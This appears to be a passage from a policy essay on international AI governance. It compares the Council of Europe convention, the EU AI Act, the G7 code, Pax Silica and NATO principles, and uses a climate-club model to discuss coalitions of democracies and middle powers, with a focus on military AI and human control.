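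The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It is legally a treaty, but for now it mostly lets governments signal support without changing their laws. Signatories still must not act to defeat its purpose. Portfolio suggests that some governments may also be wary of the conference of member states, which would start work once the convention took effect and could gradually settle what its broad wording requires.

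The G7 took a lighter approach. In October 2023, through the Hiroshima process, its members agreed on 11 principles and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. About 50 countries have joined a group of supporters that Japan launched in 2024. Companies can use the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, to publish reports on how they follow the code, and about 20 had done so by April 2025. The code calls for testing for risks such as help with biological weapons or hacking, but companies that ignore it face no penalty.

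Government scientists do more of the practical work. Britain set up the first AI safety institute in 2023, and analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described it as the blueprint for a growing network. Ten members founded the network in 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They test models together and compare methods, but they cannot stop a company from releasing a model. In 2025 the American institute dropped "safety" from its name, and so did the network.

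The EU's AI Act is the only one of these with real penalties. It applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based, and to foreign companies whose systems produce results that people use there. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. However, the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

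Some evidence also counts against the Brussels Effect. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal models from the EU because the rules were unpredictable, so a company can leave Europe out instead of changing its product everywhere. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* argues that EU privacy law spread largely because other legislatures copied it, rather than because companies adopted it by choice. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* questions the EU's view of itself as the world's standard-setter. Other legislatures are still copying the EU, however. South Korea has passed its own version of the EU AI Act, and Bradford (2025) reported that Australia, Brazil, Canada and India were working on AI laws.

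The newest coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The inclusion of two Gulf monarchies suggests that members share an interest in supply chains more than a form of government. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* warns that if the main projects are never built, the coalition could weaken confidence in American leadership.

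| Arrangement | Members | Status in late 2026 | Covers armed forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories | One ratification, not in force | No |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7 and the EU, with about 50 supporters | Voluntary code for companies | No |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members | Joint testing, no powers | No |
| EU AI Act | 27 EU countries, and foreign companies that sell there | Binding, with some duties postponed | Not if the use is exclusively military |
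| Pax Silica | The United States and at least nine others | Political declaration | No rules on how members use AI |
| NATO principles | 32 allies | Agreed in 2021, not legally binding | Yes |

### Why the rules leave out armed forces

Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe convention reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The Council's 1949 founding statute excludes defence in almost the same words, so negotiators could hardly have included defence in the convention. Under Article 3(2), governments don't have to apply the convention to national security either, but they must still respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

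Under Article 2(3), the EU's AI Act does not cover systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties make national security each member state's sole responsibility, and the Act's preamble says international law is the better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

The word "exclusively" matters for companies that sell to both civilian and military customers. Suppose a company offers the same language model to a hospital in Lyon and to the French army. Because of the hospital, the Act requires the company to document the model and, if the model is powerful enough, test it for serious risks. The army benefits from that testing. But if the army connects the model to drone footage and uses it to rank targets, the Act sets no rules for how good the ranking must be or how long an officer must spend on it.

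Experts on the convention see the exemptions as its main weakness. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) expects them, including one for most private companies' activities, to limit its effectiveness. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* concludes from the convention that UN talks may not produce a binding treaty either, and compares the talks to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. If like-minded governments would not put their security agencies under common rules, a wider group is unlikely to.

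### What NATO adds

NATO's 32 members have had common principles on military AI since October 2021. The six principles are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. Governability, the closest to human control, calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and for ways to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. "Appropriate" is also the key word in the Pentagon's directive, and NATO doesn't define it any more precisely.

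Still, unlike the other arrangements, NATO has officers who work together every day. Its forces have to share radios, ammunition and data, so they have long experience writing detailed technical standards. In 2022 NATO set up a board to turn its principles into a certification standard. In 2025 it bought a version of Maven, the American software that helps officers find and choose targets. If the allies required such software to keep logs like those described earlier, any army that wanted to connect to the shared system would have to build them in.

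If the allies published such a standard, it could also give Beijing some of the reassurance that matters in a stag hunt, although it would not show whether officers followed it. But NATO decides by consensus, so Washington could block a standard it disliked. A text can also lose force quickly when the government that wrote it loses interest, as happened with Washington's 2023 declaration on military AI.

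### When a club grows

Rules that are expensive or reduce military advantage often put governments in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a solution for climate policy in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He modelled the world as 15 regions that could each choose whether to join a club that cut emissions. Without penalties for outsiders, the only stable clubs made very small cuts. When members put a small tariff on all imports from outsiders, a large club formed and made deep cuts.

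A country joins the club if following its rules costs less than staying outside. Suppose a country cut off from the whole world market for AI would lose $5 billion a year, and an outsider's loss is proportional to the club's share of that market. A club with 25% of the market then costs each outsider $1.25 billion a year. Three countries decide in turn whether to join.

| Country | Share of the AI market | Yearly cost of the rules | Yearly loss if it stays outside | Decision |
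|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | $1.0 billion | $1.25 billion | Joins, which takes the club to 31% |
| B | 9% | $1.5 billion | $1.55 billion | Joins, which takes the club to 40% |
| C | 5% | $2.5 billion | $2.0 billion | Stays outside |

B joins only because A did, since the $1.25 billion it would lose by staying outside the original club is less than its costs. If the United States were a founding member with 30% of the market, the club would start with 55%, staying outside would cost $2.75 billion, and all three would join.

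Now suppose the United States stays outside the club and punishes countries that join. If its tariffs cost each new member $0.5 billion a year, A's total cost rises to $1.5 billion, which is more than the $1.25 billion it would lose outside. A stays out, so B does too, and the club never grows. This is close to what is happening. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* reports that American officials have threatened to retaliate against European and Japanese regulators who crack down on American companies. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good?* cites a count of 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups made to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries.

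Members of an AI club could penalize outsiders by barring their AI products from members' markets, refusing them advanced chips or rented computing power, or withholding shared test results and warnings about dangerous models. They could also cut off outsiders' armed forces from allied data networks and weapons sales.

No existing arrangement combines such a penalty with a rule. The Council of Europe convention has rules, but a country loses nothing by staying out. Pax Silica offers a place in the chip supply chain, which countries want, but does not ask members to test their models or limit their weapons. A coalition that made access to chips depend on safety rules would fit Nordhaus's model much better, but Washington, which controls much of that access, would have to agree.

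The penalties would also do little to China's armed forces, because a club can only threaten to withhold what an outsider still gets from its members. Washington already denies China advanced chips, and the EU has kept an arms embargo on it since 1989. Chinese companies that want European customers have a reason to follow European rules for chatbots, but China's military would lose nothing new by ignoring a European rule on drones. The only thing it would want in return for restraint is restraint from the United States and its allies.

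### The United States outside the coalition

Most plans for a coalition of democracies assumed the United States would lead it. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention under Biden, the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. Under Trump it has rejected global rules outright. A coalition without the United States would lack most of the companies it needs to regulate and the strongest military among the democracies.

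Bradford replies that Trump's position is the exception among large democracies and that his retreat is "an opportunity for Europe to take a leading role". This is convincing for consumer products, because American companies must obey European law to sell in Europe, whatever their president's position. It is much less convincing for weapons, because the Pentagon doesn't need European customers and most European armies depend on American equipment.

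The middle powers have some leverage over chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced ones. But those machines contain American parts, and the Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales to China partly under American pressure. So far Washington has used this leverage more than Europe has.

American policy may also change again after Trump leaves office. If a coalition kept its rules and technical work going, the next president could rejoin it, as Biden rejoined the Paris climate agreement in 2021.

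### China and Russia outside the coalition

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has called for a coalition of democracies to coordinate AI rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* finds this the least convincing part of his argument. It points out that Amodei repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons but omits the main institutional lesson of the nuclear age. The limits on nuclear testing and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both depended on agreement between Washington and Moscow.

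The objection is strongest for accidental war. Britain and France already say that humans will control their nuclear weapons, and Washington is not worried about an automated French launch against the United States. Another pledge between allies would not make Beijing's warning systems safer or ease its fear of American ones.

The case for relying on a US-China agreement is weaker for harms within countries. A Canadian law could help a person in Toronto whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a loan, but a US-China agreement would not. Democracies can also limit weapons they might use in smaller wars that involve neither superpower. Cohen and Fontaine thought the group could also try to work with autocracies, including China, on AI safety, though it should limit their involvement.

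### Clubs that harden into blocs

China already objects to exclusive groups, and the more such groups control, the more reason it has to build its own. Webster and Sherman warned in *The Fall and Rise of Techno-Globalism* (2021) that "clubs of techno-democracies or techno-autocracies" would abandon the idea that people and their technologies are connected across borders. Each side would rely on its own trusted suppliers. Countries that buy from both, as many in Africa and Southeast Asia do, would face pressure to choose one side.

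Even technical work can look partisan. In September 2025 the American institute published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less secure than American ones, and the US commerce secretary presented the results as proof of American dominance in AI. Even if the tests were sound, Chinese officials would have little reason to trust the next set.

Making membership depend on conduct instead of friendship would help, because any country that followed the rules could then join, whatever its system of government. In Nordhaus's club, for example, a country escapes the tariff by cutting emissions. By contrast, once the Council of Europe convention is in force, a country that did not help negotiate it can join only if every existing party consents to inviting it. A single government could therefore keep China out even if China accepted every article.

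Many governments would prefer not to join either bloc. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls some middle powers "technological swing states" and argues that research on the US-China rivalry often overlooks their influence. India, for example, has joined Pax Silica, but it also uses Russian weapons and abstains on or votes against many Western proposals on arms. A coalition that demanded complete loyalty would probably lose India.

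### Middle powers in 2026

Much of the energy in 2026 has come from middle powers unwilling to wait for a superpower to lead. At Davos in January, Carney urged them to band together, and in Dublin in June he called for a "third path with impact". ANI's *Canada PM Carney Calls for Middle Powers to Build Third Path* (2026) reports him as saying that Canada and the EU together had a larger population, a comparable economy and stronger defence than the United States or China. That overstates their weight. They have about 490 million people, more than the United States but about a third as many as China, and they spend far less on defence than the United States.

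Two initiatives followed at the UN in September. According to RTVI's *«Такое бывает раз в сто лет»*, which draws on The New York Times, Canada, the EU, Australia, Barbados, Brazil, India and Kenya launched "Partners for Multilateralism" on the 21st. Another 15 countries joined its declaration, which covers trade and reform of international institutions as well as AI. Carney wants small groups to work out solutions and then offer them to the UN for others to join.

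The next day, 20 countries and the EU issued a statement on the most advanced AI models. It asked UN members to consider creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists Germany, South Africa and Turkey among the signatories, and reports that Carney had also discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates bank regulation and was chaired by Carney from 2011 to 2018. China and the United States are both members, so it would be a model for including rivals.

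These groups are not really coalitions of democracies. The September signatories included Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, as Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) points out. Britain did not sign, although Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN that the country would lead work on a global AI agreement. Carney calls his approach "variable geometry", in which different countries work together on different subjects, and the climate coalition he gave as an example used Chinese technical standards.

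The proposals share a few weaknesses. Michael Manulak of Carleton University in Ottawa argues that coalitions built on personal ties between leaders could collapse when governments change, according to HeadTopics' *Carney's Ad Hoc Coalitions Raise Concerns Over Sidelining UN*. The Shenzhen understanding has the same problem. Finland's ambassador to Canada replied that such coalitions are meant to complement the UN. Canada also has no broad AI law to offer as a model. It has chosen targeted laws and its own computing capacity instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook*.

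Others want more formal commitments. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, reports that Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to draw up a Middle Power Charter, and argues that AI governance should be central to it. McElroy (2026), in *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI*, also wants middle powers to find a way to proceed without Washington.

Military AI is largely missing from these plans. The September statement was about companies' models escaping control, and the charter is about technological independence. Middle powers have worked on weapons mainly through the military AI summits and the Geneva talks, but they have not yet got both superpowers to sign anything demanding.

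### Running both routes at once

Britain has already tried combining the two approaches. Two months before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023, Bradford (2023) described its choice as inviting China or holding a smaller meeting of the G7 and other democracies. Britain invited China, which the Carnegie analysts called politically difficult but correct, and China endorsed the summit's broad declaration. The same effort led to a network of safety institutes, without China, in which countries that trusted each other shared their test methods.

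The same division could work for military AI. Washington and Beijing would deal with the decisions that could start a war between them, which no coalition can settle on their behalf. Allies and middle powers would work on what human control requires in practice, such as how long a review should take or what a drone should do when it loses its radio link. They could test their answers in exercises and publish them. If American and Chinese officials ever had to define a "major military action", they could borrow wording that had already been tested.

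The two efforts could also interfere with each other. If a coalition made denying chips to China its main purpose, Beijing would have less reason to trust the coalition's definitions of human control. Keeping the technical standards separate from chip policy would reduce that problem. Publishing the middle powers' standards early would make it harder for a weak US-China definition to become the default.

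The two powers and the middle powers will both be at the G20 next year, when Britain takes over the presidency. The G20's members include the United States, China, Russia, the EU, Canada and India. The G20 quickly widened the 2015 US-China pledge on hacking, but it had an agreed text to work from. Neither group has yet written such a text on human control of major military action.
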